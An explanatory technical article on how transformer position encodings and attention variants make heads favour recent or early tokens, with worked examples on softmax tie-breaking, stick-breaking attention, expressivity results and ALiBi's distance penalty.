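# How position encodings make attention heads favour recent or early tokens

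## How a head chooses between two matching tokens

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token's vector to another's. A position encoding is anything designers build in so that token order can affect how the heads do this.

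A name may appear in the opening paragraph of a text and again near the end, and both occurrences may match a head's query equally well. The position encoding then partly determines how much attention the head gives to each. Some encodings favour the recent occurrence by construction, while others leave any preference to be learned in training. Researchers disagree about whether the most widely used encoding makes attention fade with distance.

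### Queries, keys and scores

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, key and value. The query encodes what kind of token would be relevant to this one, the key encodes what kind of token this is, and the value holds the information that the head copies when it attends to this token.

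To process a token, the head computes a score for each key. It multiplies the token's query by the key coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of coordinates. In the original transformer, each head used 64 coordinates, so it divided by 8, and a difference of 4 between two sums became a difference of 0.5 between two scores.

A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. It exponentiates every score and divides by the total:

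weight of key j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all visible keys

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head's output is the average of the value vectors, each counted according to its weight.

"Visible" refers to the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforced it by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) explain in *Train Short, Test Long* that a language model in training makes many predictions over a text at once, and the mask ensures that only tokens to the left influence each one. Without it, a model learning to predict the next word could look at that word.

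Each transformer layer has several heads working in parallel, and the model stacks many layers, with six in the original transformer and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer adds its output to the vectors it received. So from the second layer on, the vector at position 900 contains information about its own token and information that heads in lower layers have moved there from earlier positions.

### The ratio of two weights

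Take any two visible keys and divide the weight of one by the weight of the other. Both weights have the same denominator, so it cancels:

weight of A ÷ weight of B = exp(score of A) ÷ exp(score of B) = exp(score of A − score of B)

The ratio of A's attention weight to B's depends only on the difference between their scores. It stays the same even if a thousand other keys receive most of the attention.

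| Score gap | Ratio of weights | How the two keys split their joint weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% and 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% and 38% |
| 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% and 27% |
| 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 88% and 12% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% and 0.7% |

A gap of 0.5 gives a blend with a lean to one side. A gap of 5 is close to an outright choice.

Only the differences between a query's scores affect its attention weights, so adding the same amount to all of them has no effect. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) proves that this holds even when the amount varies from query to query and depends on the query's content. A term that depends only on the query's position therefore cannot break a tie between two keys. To favour one key over another, a position encoding must change their scores by different amounts.

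Multiplying all the scores by a positive number multiplies the gaps between them by the same number. A factor of ten turns a gap of 0.5 into a gap of 5, which raises the ratio between the two attention weights from 1.65 to 148. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) describes the limit as the factor grows, where the order of the scores alone determines the attention. A tiny positional difference can therefore have almost no effect in a head with small query and key vectors but determine which token gets most of the attention in a head with large ones.

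### Two matches, 10 and 100 tokens back

Suppose the query is at position 1,000, and the keys at positions 990 and 900 have identical content that fits the query, so both are matches. Their distances from the query (query position minus key position) are 10 and 100. The other 998 visible keys, including the one at the query's own token, are non-matches.

If the score depends on content alone, the two matching tokens get the same score, because the query is compared with the same key vector both times. Their attention weights are therefore equal, and neither can get more than half of the attention, however good the match. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) use this fact in a proof about a sequence of three tokens in which the last two are the same. They show that, without a position encoding, a head at the last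 token must give each copy a weight below one half. With five copies, each would get at most one fifth.

Each match's share of the attention weight depends on the content margin, which is how much higher a match scores than a non-match when position plays no part. If every non-match scores 0 and each of the two matches scores 6, each match gets 22% of the weight. The 998 non-matches get 55% between them, though each one's share is negligible. If the margin rises to 10, each match gets 49%. The larger margin shifts weight from the non-matches to the matches but doesn't favour one match over the other. The head therefore returns an even mixture of the two value vectors, which is of little use if one represents an old address and the other a new one.

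If position raises the score of the nearer match by 0.5, the weights become 32% and 20% with a margin of 6, and 61% and 37% with a margin of 10. In both cases, the ratio before rounding is 1.65 to 1.

This head has a recency preference because, when two matches have equal content, the nearer one scores higher. If the match at distance 100 scored higher instead, the head would have a primacy preference. "Preference" here means only that one score is higher than the other. The term or rule that produces this difference breaks the tie.

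A head's preference between two distances does not determine how it treats other distances. It might favour distance 10 over distance 100 but also 300 over 100, or give its highest score to one fixed offset, such as the token just before the query. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) calls a positional term recency-favouring only if, for every pair of visible keys, the later key gets at least as large a term as the earlier one.

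Identical content is also an idealisation. It holds exactly only in the first layer of a model that adds no position information to its tokens. In later layers, the vectors at positions 900 and 990 have taken in different context. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that the first layer of a model with no position encoding can compute each token's absolute position, using only the causal mask for order. Barbero and colleagues point out that the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, a general result about what networks can represent, and they regard this as a practical limitation. Holding content equal is still useful because it isolates position's contribution to the score gap.

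There are four common ways for designers to treat position, and they treat the tied pair very differently.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty from every score in proportion to distance, at a fixed rate for each head. The nearer of two matches with equal content therefore always scores higher.

A model with learned position vectors, such as GPT-3, learns one vector for each absolute position and adds it to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input. This design favours neither nearby nor distant tokens, so any preference for either comes from training.

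The Llama and Gemma models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The attention score then depends on both the tokens' content and the distance between them, and the trained query and key vectors determine which distance scores highest.

A NoPE ("no position encoding") transformer adds no positional term to its attention scores or embeddings. Its only information about token order comes from the causal mask, which limits what earlier layers can gather at each position.

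### Scores, weights, accumulated influence and output

A position encoding is different from a position bias. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) says, roughly, that research on encodings is about how attention represents order, while research on position bias is about how a given architecture processes it. Papers in both areas use the words "recency" and "primacy", which refer to at least four different quantities.

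The most basic is the score, which encodings such as ALiBi and RoPE act on directly. For scores, a recency preference has the exact meaning given above.

In a single head, the difference between two keys' scores fixes the ratio of their attention weights, but the size of each weight also depends on all the competing keys. A head can therefore strongly prefer the more recent of two matching tokens and still give most of its attention to other tokens, so small weights on both matches don't rule out a recency preference. It is probably more common to make the opposite mistake and infer a recency preference because a head's average attention leans towards recent tokens. Those tokens may simply be better matches, because text tends to stay on its subject for a while.

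A token's effect on a head's output also depends on more than the attention weight it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) show in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that which token a head reads from is separable from what it copies and how it writes the result. A head can give a token 90% of its weight and copy almost nothing from it if that token's value vector is close to zero.

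Over several layers, the causal mask can also give early tokens more influence, even when every score is tied. Suppose there are three tokens and no position encoding, and each query spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it can see. After one layer, the third token's vector consists of one third of each token. The second layer averages the vectors produced by the first, so the first token's share of the third token's vector rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3, or 61%, against 28% for the second token and 11% for the third. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the general case in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* and find that the causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens as depth increases. The three-token example leaves out the step in which each layer adds its output to the vector it received. Herasimchyk and colleagues find that this step shifts influence towards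 recent tokens.

Finally, we can test which occurrence the model's prediction follows. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) does this with prompts in which one "anchor" token recurs at regular intervals among random tokens and appears once more at the end. It reports how much probability the model gives to the token that followed each earlier anchor, averaged over thousands of random prompts. Mistral, a transformer, favoured late occurrences. Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which has no attention heads, favoured early ones. A preference for early occurrences in the output therefore does not prove that attention scores favour them.

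Two results that look contradictory can both be right because they measure different quantities. Wu and colleagues multiply attention weights through a stack of layers and find that the bias towards early tokens grows with depth. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measure how strongly each input position drives the next-word prediction at each layer, on short texts. They find that the bias towards recent tokens increases steadily from layer to layer, while a slight bias towards early tokens shrinks.

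Attention and accuracy sometimes vary together. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) compares a model's accuracy at retrieving an item from a long list with the attention the item receives. In the layers involved in retrieval, attention was higher when the item was at the start or end of the prompt than when it was in the middle, and accuracy varied in a similar way. This is decent evidence that attention weights drive the output in this task, but weaker evidence about position encodings, because the paper traces part of the attention pattern to positional information in the hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

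### The earliest match and the first position

Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. A sink need not be a match, though attention to it is easy to mistake for a primacy preference. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. The marker has nothing to do with apostrophes and seems to serve as a default target when there is no match.

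In the running example, suppose that position 1 takes 60% of the weight and each match takes 20%. A plot of attention against position would show a tall peak at the start of the text, but the head has no primacy preference, because the matches at distances 10 and 100 still get equal weight. Under softmax, the ratio between two keys' weights depends only on their own scores, so the score at position 1, however high, cannot change how the two matches split the rest.

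Bajaj and colleagues conjecture that sinks strengthen primacy by affecting which earlier occurrence certain heads select. Within a single head, a sink at the first position cannot change which of two later matches gets more attention. It could affect the choice if the earliest match were at the sink's position or close enough to share its high scores, or if the effect came through other layers. Their recurring-anchor prompts begin with the anchor token, so the earliest match is where sinks usually form, and a high probability for the token after that first anchor could come from either source.

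## What choosing the latest or the earliest match makes possible

When two matches tie, softmax attention blends the old address with the new one. Theorists often study simpler heads that never blend. *Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) defines the main versions. In unique hard attention, the key with the highest score gets all the attention weight, and a fixed rule settles ties. Leftmost tie-breaking picks the earliest tied key, and rightmost picks the latest. With the query at position 1,000 and tied matches at 900 and 990, a leftmost head reads only from position 900 and a rightmost head only from position 990.

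In average-hard attention, tied keys share the weight equally. Softmax attention approaches average-hard attention as we multiply all the scores by an ever larger number, because tied scores stay tied. A softmax head therefore can't become a rightmost head just by scaling up its queries and keys, unless something first makes the tied scores differ.

### Separating tied scores with a small positional term

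Suppose a text has n tokens, and each key has a content score of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Strobl and colleagues add j/(2n) to the score of the key at position j to select the latest match, or subtract it to select the earliest. For n = 1,000, the scores are as follows.

| Key | Content score | Plus j/(2n) | Minus j/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match at 900 | 1 | 1.450 | 0.550 |
| Match at 990 | 1 | 1.495 | 0.505 |
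| Non-match at 1,000 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 |

Position 990 scores highest with the plus sign, and position 900 with the minus sign. The non-match scores lower in both cases because j/(2n) never exceeds one half, while the content margin is 1, so position only decides between keys whose content scores are equal.

A larger term would break this. If we added j/5 instead, the match at 990 would score 199 and the non-match at 1,000 would score 200, so the head would read from the query's own token. To prevent this in any text, the term must vary by less than the content margin across all visible positions.

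Some content margins shrink as the text gets longer. Strobl and colleagues also need heads that compare whole numbers, which their model stores as fractions of n. The score for an equal number can exceed the score for an unequal one by as little as 1/n², so they shrink the tie-breaker to j/(2n³) to keep it below that margin. At n = 1,000, the margin is one millionth, and the scores of our two matches differ by 0.000000045. This difference is still enough to break the tie because hard attention picks the highest score, however small the gap.

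The rightmost version also needs a default position to attend to when nothing matches. Strobl and colleagues give this position a score of 3/4, above every non-match and below every match. The start-of-text marker seems to have a similar role for the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B.

### Finding the latest write on a tape

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) use a different tie-breaker to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape of numbered cells. For each step of the machine, their transformer generates one token that records what the machine wrote and which way it moved, and it never stores the whole tape.

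To read a cell's current symbol, a head must find the latest step at which the machine wrote there. Earlier writes to the same cell match just as well on content, but their symbols are out of date. The head compares cell numbers using normalised vectors whose product is exactly 1 when the numbers are equal. For neighbouring numbers i and i − 1, the product is at least 1/(2i⁴) below 1. Merrill and Sabharwal subtract a penalty that is smaller than 1/(2i⁴) at position i and shrinks as the position increases. Among writes to the same cell, the latest has the smallest penalty and so scores highest.

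This penalty doesn't require a position encoding. A head that spreads its weight evenly over i tokens, and copies a 1 from the first token and a 0 from each of the others, outputs 1/i. Other heads produce 1/(i−1), 1/(i−2) and 1/(i−3) in the same way. Taking differences between neighbouring fractions three times over gives 6 ÷ (i(i−1)(i−2)(i−3)), and the construction divides this by 100. At position 10 the penalty is about 0.000012, against a limit of 0.00005. (For the first four positions, where the formula would divide by zero or come close to it, Merrill and Sabharwal define the penalty separately.)

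The proof assumes average-hard attention and a numerical precision, in bits, that grows slowly with the length of the text. The result changes if the precision is fixed.

### Why an earliest-match model is weaker

In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) ask what a model loses if all its heads break ties to the left. Their models have unique hard attention, no position encoding and a fixed number of bits. The causal mask is strict, so a token can attend only to earlier tokens and not to itself. They study which sets of strings such a model can recognise when the strings may be of any length.

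They find that leftmost models are strictly weaker than rightmost ones. A rightmost model can imitate a leftmost head in two layers. The first layer marks every match that has another match before it, so it marks position 990 but not position 900. The head in the second layer then searches for an unmarked match, which is position 900.

Leftmost heads, though, can't imitate rightmost ones. A rightmost head can read the token just before the query by treating every earlier token as a match and taking the latest, but a leftmost head that matches the same tokens always reads the first token of the text.

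The loss matters most when a text overwrites a stored bit and then reads it. Suppose a text uses three kinds of instruction, "write 0", "write 1" and "read". After "write 0, write 1", a read should return 1. If another "write 0" follows, the next read should return 0. A rightmost head can match every write instruction and copy the bit from the latest one. A leftmost head that matches the same instructions always copies from the first one, so in this example it returns 0 at every read.

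Extra layers help only a little. One layer can mark every write that has another write before it, and the next can find the earliest marked write, which is the second in the text. Another layer can find the third. But the number of layers is fixed, so this method fails on a text with enough writes.

Jerad and colleagues prove that leftmost models cannot implement a one-bit memory, by showing that these models are exactly equivalent to a class of automata. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a finite number of states. Automata in this class can never return to a state they have left, but a one-bit memory must be able to go from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Similarly, the machine that Strobl and colleagues build to imitate a single leftmost head changes state at the first match and never again, while their machine for a rightmost head can change state at every match.

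Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what comes before or after a point in a sequence, gives another way to compare rightmost and leftmost models. Jerad and colleagues cite a proof by Yang and colleagues that rightmost models can express everything in this logic, including statements with "since", such as "there was a write of 1, and there has been no other write since". Leftmost models are limited to statements built from "at some earlier position", so they can check whether certain words occur in a given order with gaps between them, but cannot in general check whether they occur side by side.

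### What the result says about softmax

Li and Cotterell (2025) had characterised softmax transformers with a fixed number of bits, the same strict mask and no position encoding. Jerad and colleagues combine the two results to conclude that these transformers recognise exactly the same languages as leftmost models.

When scores are tied, softmax splits the weight evenly, so the equivalence doesn't mean that softmax heads prefer the earliest match. It is about what whole models can recognise, and the two kinds of model share the limitation that neither can reliably isolate the latest match.

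Jerad and colleagues suggest that this could explain why transformers struggle with the write-and-read task, as Liu and colleagues (2023) found. They also suggest it may partly explain the success of ALiBi, whose distance penalty approximates rightmost tie-breaking. Both are plausible, but the paper is purely theoretical and includes no experiments.

The result is compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer, which finds the latest write without any position encoding, because the two assume different numbers of bits. At position 1,000 the transformer's penalty is about 0.00000000000006. Ordinary 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so subtracting the penalty from a score of 1 leaves the score unchanged. A model with more bits could use the penalty for longer texts, but any fixed number of bits is too few for a long enough text.

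A position encoding can also restore the ability to choose the latest or earliest match. Strobl and colleagues prove that an average-hard transformer can do everything a unique-hard one can if it receives three simple functions of each token's position i: i/n, its square, and 1/(i+2). Their proof uses real numbers without rounding. So the weakness that Jerad and colleagues prove applies to models without position encoding, at unlimited length. It doesn't show that a language model with ALiBi or rotary embeddings must fail on the texts it normally processes.

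### Why softmax only approximates the choice

Adding j/(2n) to the scores makes a hard-attention head give all its weight to the later of our two matches, but it has very little effect in a softmax head. The matches score 1.495 and 1.450, a gap of 0.045, so the ratio of their weights is exp(0.045), or 1.046 to 1. The later match gets only 51% of their joint weight.

The weight spreads further when there are more matches. If every tenth token in a text of 1,000 is a match, there are 100 matches, and neighbouring ones differ in score by 0.005. The latest match gets 1.3% of the weight that goes to matches, and the earliest gets 0.8%. Without the term, each would get 1%.

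Multiplying all the scores by a large number sharpens the choice. A factor of about 100 gives position 990 nearly 99% of the joint weight in our example. But the scores of two matches on neighbouring tokens differ by only 0.0005, and separating those equally well takes a factor of more than 9,000. In a text ten times as long, the gap is ten times smaller and the factor has to be ten times larger, so no fixed factor works at every length.

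The head could use a larger positional term instead, but position can then outweigh content. A gap of 4.6 between neighbouring tokens gives the later one 99% of their joint weight. Over 1,000 tokens, those gaps add up to about 4,600, so a match at the start of the text would get more weight than a non-match at the end only if its content score were more than 4,600 higher. ALiBi, a soft tie-breaker of this kind, has the same trade-off.

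### Stick-breaking attention

Another solution is to replace the softmax with a rule that favours the latest match by design. Tan, Courville and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention*, start at the token just before the query and work backwards. The head begins with a stick of length 1, which represents all the attention weight it has to give. Each key takes a fraction of whatever is left when its turn comes:

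fraction b = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score))

weight of a key = its own b × product of (1 − b) over all nearer keys

A high score gives a fraction close to 1, so a strong match leaves almost no attention for the keys behind it. In the following example with three keys, the nearest key doesn't match and the other two match equally well.

| Distance | Score | Fraction taken | Stick-breaking weight | Softmax weight |
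|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (non-match) | −3 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 (match) | 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 49.9% |
| 3 (match) | 3 | 95.3% | 4.3% | 49.9% |

The non-match takes 4.7% of the stick and leaves 95.3%. The nearer match takes 95.3% of that, or 90.7% of the whole stick. The farther match takes nearly all of the remaining 4.5%, and the last 0.2% goes to no key. Since the weights needn't sum to 1, a head that finds no match can attend to almost nothing.

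Tan and colleagues show that when two keys have equal scores, the nearer one always gets at least as much weight as the other. If no other key lies between them, the ratio of the nearer key's weight to the other's is 1 + exp(score), which is 21 to 1 for a score of 3 but only 2 to 1 for a score of 0. Any keys in between increase this ratio, whereas under softmax the ratio of two weights depends only on their own scores.

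In the running example, suppose both matches score 3 and every non-match scores −6. The match at distance 10 then gets 93% of the weight and the match at distance 100 gets 3.5%. The head needs no position encoding for this, because the rule itself accounts for the order of the keys. A high score further back cannot reduce a nearer match's weight, because each key's weight depends only on its own score and the scores of keys closer to the query.

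Tan and colleagues credit Csordás and colleagues (2021) with an earlier, similar construction called geometric attention. Csordás and colleagues used it in an encoder, a model whose tokens can attend both backwards and forwards. The name comes from the geometric distribution, in which the probability that the first success in a series of trials comes at trial k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, where p is the probability of success on each trial. In geometric attention, each key is a trial with its own probability of success, which depends on its score.

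To test the overwritten-memory case, Tan and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences that assign values to variables and give a variable a new value after each query about it. The model must answer each query with the variable's current value. The softmax model, which used rotary embeddings, handled up to 128 variable–value pairs, while the stick-breaking model handled 192, the largest number they tried. In a smaller softmax model, they found a head that attended to an outdated assignment on the third query for the same variable. They think rotary embeddings may be at a disadvantage in models with so few layers and dimensions, so these results are only tentative evidence about large models.

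They also trained ordinary language models. With 3 billion parameters, the stick-breaking model averaged 64.1% on a set of standard benchmarks, against 63.3% for a softmax model with rotary embeddings and the same training. With 1 billion, the figures were 59.5% and 58.8%. These differences are small, but they suggest that a built-in preference for the latest match doesn't harm general language modelling. Training was slower, though. In their implementation, the 1-billion-parameter model processed 29% fewer tokens per day than with an optimised softmax.

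### Latest exact match attention

Stick-breaking attention still gives some weight to weaker and older matches. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) removes that weight. Each head keeps only the sign, +1 or −1, of each coordinate of its queries and keys. It then attends only to the latest earlier token whose key equals the query in every coordinate, and copies that token's value vector. If no key matches exactly, the head returns zeros.

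A program can run such a head as a dictionary. For each new token, it looks up the token's query, then stores the token's value under its key. If that key is already in the dictionary, the new value overwrites the old one, so the dictionary keeps only the latest value for each key. The lookup time doesn't grow with the length of the text until the dictionary is nearly full. Brösamle proves that a transformer with these heads, if allowed to generate intermediate tokens, can simulate a word-RAM, an abstract model of an ordinary computer with numbered memory cells. The transformer reads a memory cell by retrieving the latest value written to it, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

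Training is harder because a small change to a query usually leaves all its signs unchanged, so the slope that the training algorithm relies on is usually zero. Brösamle therefore trains with a version of stick-breaking attention and gradually hardens it. With 64 coordinates, an identical query and key have a product of 64, and the next highest possible product is 62. During training a threshold rises from 0 to 63, so by the end only an exact match exceeds it. The cutoff then becomes sharper until it is close to all or nothing. The training algorithm also replaces the slope of the sign function with that of a smooth curve.

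Brösamle trained exact-match language models with 29 million to 834 million parameters on educational web text. From 77 million parameters upwards, their loss only matched that of softmax transformers 55–57% as large, so the largest model predicted text about as well as a softmax transformer with around 465 million parameters. The largest model was also clearly worse than softmax at retrieving a number from a long, repetitive text. But in a small recall task where the same token appeared with several partners, the exact-match models predicted the most recent partner, while softmax models spread their predictions over the alternatives.

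When Brösamle trained the 77-million-parameter model with stick-breaking attention and unrounded queries and keys, its loss was slightly lower than with softmax. This suggests that the models are limited by the rounding and the exact-match requirement, or by the difficulty of training with them, and probably not by the preference for the latest match. In the largest model, about 10% of the heads never found a match.

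## ALiBi's linear penalty on distance

Stick-breaking and exact-match heads pick the latest match by replacing the softmax. ALiBi keeps the softmax and lowers each key's score in proportion to its distance from the query. Press and colleagues designed it so that a model could train on short texts and then process longer ones. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the rule is:

score = content score − slope × (i − j)

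The content score is the usual scaled dot product of query and key. ALiBi subtracts the penalty after scaling, so the scaling doesn't shrink it. ALiBi applies the penalty in every layer but adds nothing to the token embeddings or value vectors. The query's own token is at distance 0, so it has no penalty.

Some software adds slope × j to each score instead. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, cite a widely used implementation of BLOOM, a multilingual language model. The two versions differ only by slope × i, which cancels in the softmax. The slope × j version resembles Strobl and colleagues' tie-breaker j/(2n), except that ALiBi's bonus per token doesn't shrink as the text gets longer.

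### Why the slopes are fixed

Each head in a layer has its own slope. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With 16 heads, Press and colleagues start at 1/√2 and divide by √2 each time, which also ends at 1/256. In general, the first of n slopes is 2^(−8/n), and each later slope is the previous one multiplied by 2^(−8/n).

Training ALiBi's slopes along with the rest of the model made training 3% slower, and the resulting models did not extrapolate well to longer texts. About ten sets of slopes were then tried by hand, and the best sets had slopes between 0 and 1, with more of them towards 0. Slopes drawn at random from an exponential distribution sometimes worked too, but the results varied a lot.

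Press and colleagues therefore chose the final set of slopes by experiment on Wikipedia articles, not from a theory of how far apart related words tend to be. They then used it unchanged on novels and in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Most later ALiBi models have kept it.

### From a linear penalty to exponential decay

In the softmax, the subtraction becomes a multiplication:

exp(content score − slope × distance) = exp(content score) × exp(−slope × distance)

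Each extra token of distance multiplies a key's weight, relative to the other keys, by exp(−slope). At slope 1/2 this factor is 0.61, so the relative weight halves about every 1.4 tokens. At slope 1/256 it is 0.996, so the relative weight halves about every 177 tokens.

For our two matches at distances 10 and 100, the content scores cancel, leaving a score gap of 90 × slope. At slope 1/2 the gap is 45, and the nearer match gets practically all of their joint weight. At slope 1/256 the gap is 0.35, which gives a weight ratio of 1.42 to 1, so the farther match gets 41% of the joint weight.

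Now suppose that a long context has a match at every tenth token, at distances 10, 20, 30 and so on. Each match gets exp(−10 × slope) times the weight of the next nearer one. Summing this geometric series gives the latest match's share of the weight that goes to matches:

share of the latest match = 1 − exp(−10 × slope)

The latest match gets 99% of the attention at slope 1/2 but only 4% at slope 1/256, where the latest 18 matches together get about half. A head with a steep slope therefore comes close to the rightmost tie-breaking used in theoretical work, which selects only the last of several equal matches, while a head with a shallow slope averages over many recent matches.

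| Slope | Score gap, distance 10 against 100 | Nearer match's share of the two | Latest match's share, one match every 10 tokens | Reach with a content margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 45 | ~100% | 99% | 20 tokens |
| 1/4 | 22.5 | ~100% | 92% | 40 |
| 1/8 | 11.3 | ~100% | 71% | 80 |
| 1/16 | 5.6 | 99.6% | 46% | 160 |
| 1/32 | 2.8 | 94% | 27% | 320 |
| 1/64 | 1.4 | 80% | 14% | 640 |
| 1/128 | 0.70 | 67% | 8% | 1,280 |
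| 1/256 | 0.35 | 59% | 4% | 2,560 |

Training cannot change the gaps in the second column, because they depend only on the slope. Larger query and key vectors increase a head's content margins, but the scores of two matches with equal content still differ by exactly 90 × slope. In the hard-attention constructions, by contrast, multiplying every score by a large number also multiplies the tie-breaker.

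### How far away a match can be

The last column of the table shows the price of the recency preference. A non-match at the query's own position has no penalty, so a match at distance d outscores it only if

content margin > slope × d

With a margin of 10, the penalty cancels a match's advantage at a distance of 20 tokens for slope 1/2 and 2,560 tokens for slope 1/256. In the running example, the steep head gives the match at distance 10 a score of 10 − 5 = 5 and the match at distance 100 a score of 10 − 50 = −40, so the nearer match gets 98% of the attention. Without the nearer match, the head would spread its attention over the last few tokens, with 39% on the query's own, and still largely ignore the farther match. The flat head gives the two matches 58% and 41%, and less than 1% to everything else.

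To get half the attention, a single match must have as much weight as all the non-matches combined. If every non-match has a content score of 0, their combined weight before normalisation is about 1 ÷ (1 − exp(−slope)). This is 2.5 at slope 1/2 and 256 at slope 1/256, because the flatter head penalises distant non-matches less. The match's margin in content score must therefore exceed slope × distance by the natural logarithm of that combined weight. A margin of 10 is enough up to a distance of 18 tokens at slope 1/2 and about 1,140 tokens at slope 1/256.

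A distant key can receive more attention than a nearby one if it matches the query better. A key at distance 100 receives more than a key at distance 10 if its content score is higher by more than 90 × slope. That threshold is 45 in the steepest head but only 0.35 in the flattest, so in flat heads a slightly better match often matters more than recency.

Press and colleagues tested whether their models benefit from distant text. A model trained on 512 tokens at a time predicted text better with longer inputs only when the text was cut into separate segments. Its perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, was 19.73 on segments of 512 tokens and 18.40 on segments of 3,072. The first tokens of each segment have little context, and longer segments mean fewer such tokens. When Press and colleagues instead moved the window forward one token at a time, so that nearly every prediction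 had a full window of context, perplexity was 17.98 with 512 tokens and 18.30 with 3,072.

"Train Short, Test Long" concluded that ALiBi might not be using contexts longer than those it trained on. The penalty's size could be part of the reason, since even the head with the smallest slope subtracts 12 from the attention score of a token 3,072 positions back. The experiment can't separate the penalty's effect from that of training only on short texts.

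When training and test sequences are the same length, the recency preference seems to do no harm, and it helps in small models. On Wikipedia text with 3,072 tokens, perplexity was 17.60 with ALiBi, 18.57 with rotary embeddings and 18.67 with the original transformer's fixed wave-like position vectors. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on far more text, perplexity with 2,048 tokens was almost equal, at 8.84 with ALiBi and 8.83 with the wave-like vectors. Press and colleagues suggest that a built-in recency preference is most useful when training data are limited.

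### Weights that round to zero

Schröder and colleagues show that ALiBi's penalty makes many attention weights underflow, meaning they are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, exp(x) starts to lose precision when x falls to about −87 and becomes exactly zero at about −92. If all content scores are 0, a head with slope 1/2 reaches −87 at a distance of 175 tokens, and a head with slope 1/256 at 22,358. Schröder and colleagues call a head "blind" to keys beyond this distance.

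For a query with 2,048 tokens available, they calculate that 36.6% of the weights in a layer of 16 heads are past the limit. By the same calculation, nine of the 16 heads cannot attend to at least some of the text. The head with the steepest slope, 0.71, can attend only 124 tokens back.

They also measured underflow in three published models, BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT, on web documents of up to 8,192 tokens. The measured shares were close to the calculated ones. All three models had trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and their predictions became much worse from about 3,000 tokens onwards. But the decline did not follow the share of underflowed weights, so the unfamiliar length could be the cause.

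Underflow adds little to the limit the penalty already sets. At slope 1/2, a match with a margin of 10 gets less weight than a non-match at the query's own position once the match is more than 20 tokens away. At 175 tokens, it would have about 10^−34 times the non-match's weight, and rounding that to zero has no visible effect on the output. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the rounding may matter more in training, because it removes the learning signal that a tiny weight still carries. However, that signal is proportional to the weight, so it would already be close to zero just before the cutoff.

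They trained small models with 148 million parameters to look for effects on behaviour, and tried four remedies. Clamping limits the penalty to 87. Respaced slopes spread the distances at which heads can no longer attend to tokens across the length of the context. A logarithmic penalty replaces the distance d with ln(d + 1). Soft capping limits the content scores to between −50 and 50 and leaves the penalty unchanged.

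They tested retrieval in two ways. In the passkey test, the prompt gives a password twice, followed by repetitive filler, and the model must repeat the password. In the needle test, the password appears once in the middle of a real document. The scores below summarise accuracy over a range of distances, averaged over three training runs, with a maximum of 1. "Near" means distances up to the training length of 2,048 tokens, and "far" means distances from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

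| Penalty | Passkey, near | Passkey, far | Needle, near | Needle, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default ALiBi | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Clamped | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Respaced slopes | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Logarithmic | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Soft-capped content | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Steep slopes only | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Flat slopes only | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

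Clamping removes the underflow the penalty causes, but its results differ from default ALiBi's by no more than run-to-run variation. The logarithmic penalty made a large difference, but it also changes the scores at ordinary distances. For our two matches at slope 1/2, it reduces the gap from 45 to 1.1, so the nearer match gets only three times the weight of the farther one. These results suggest that the size of the penalty within the normal range matters much more than the underflow.

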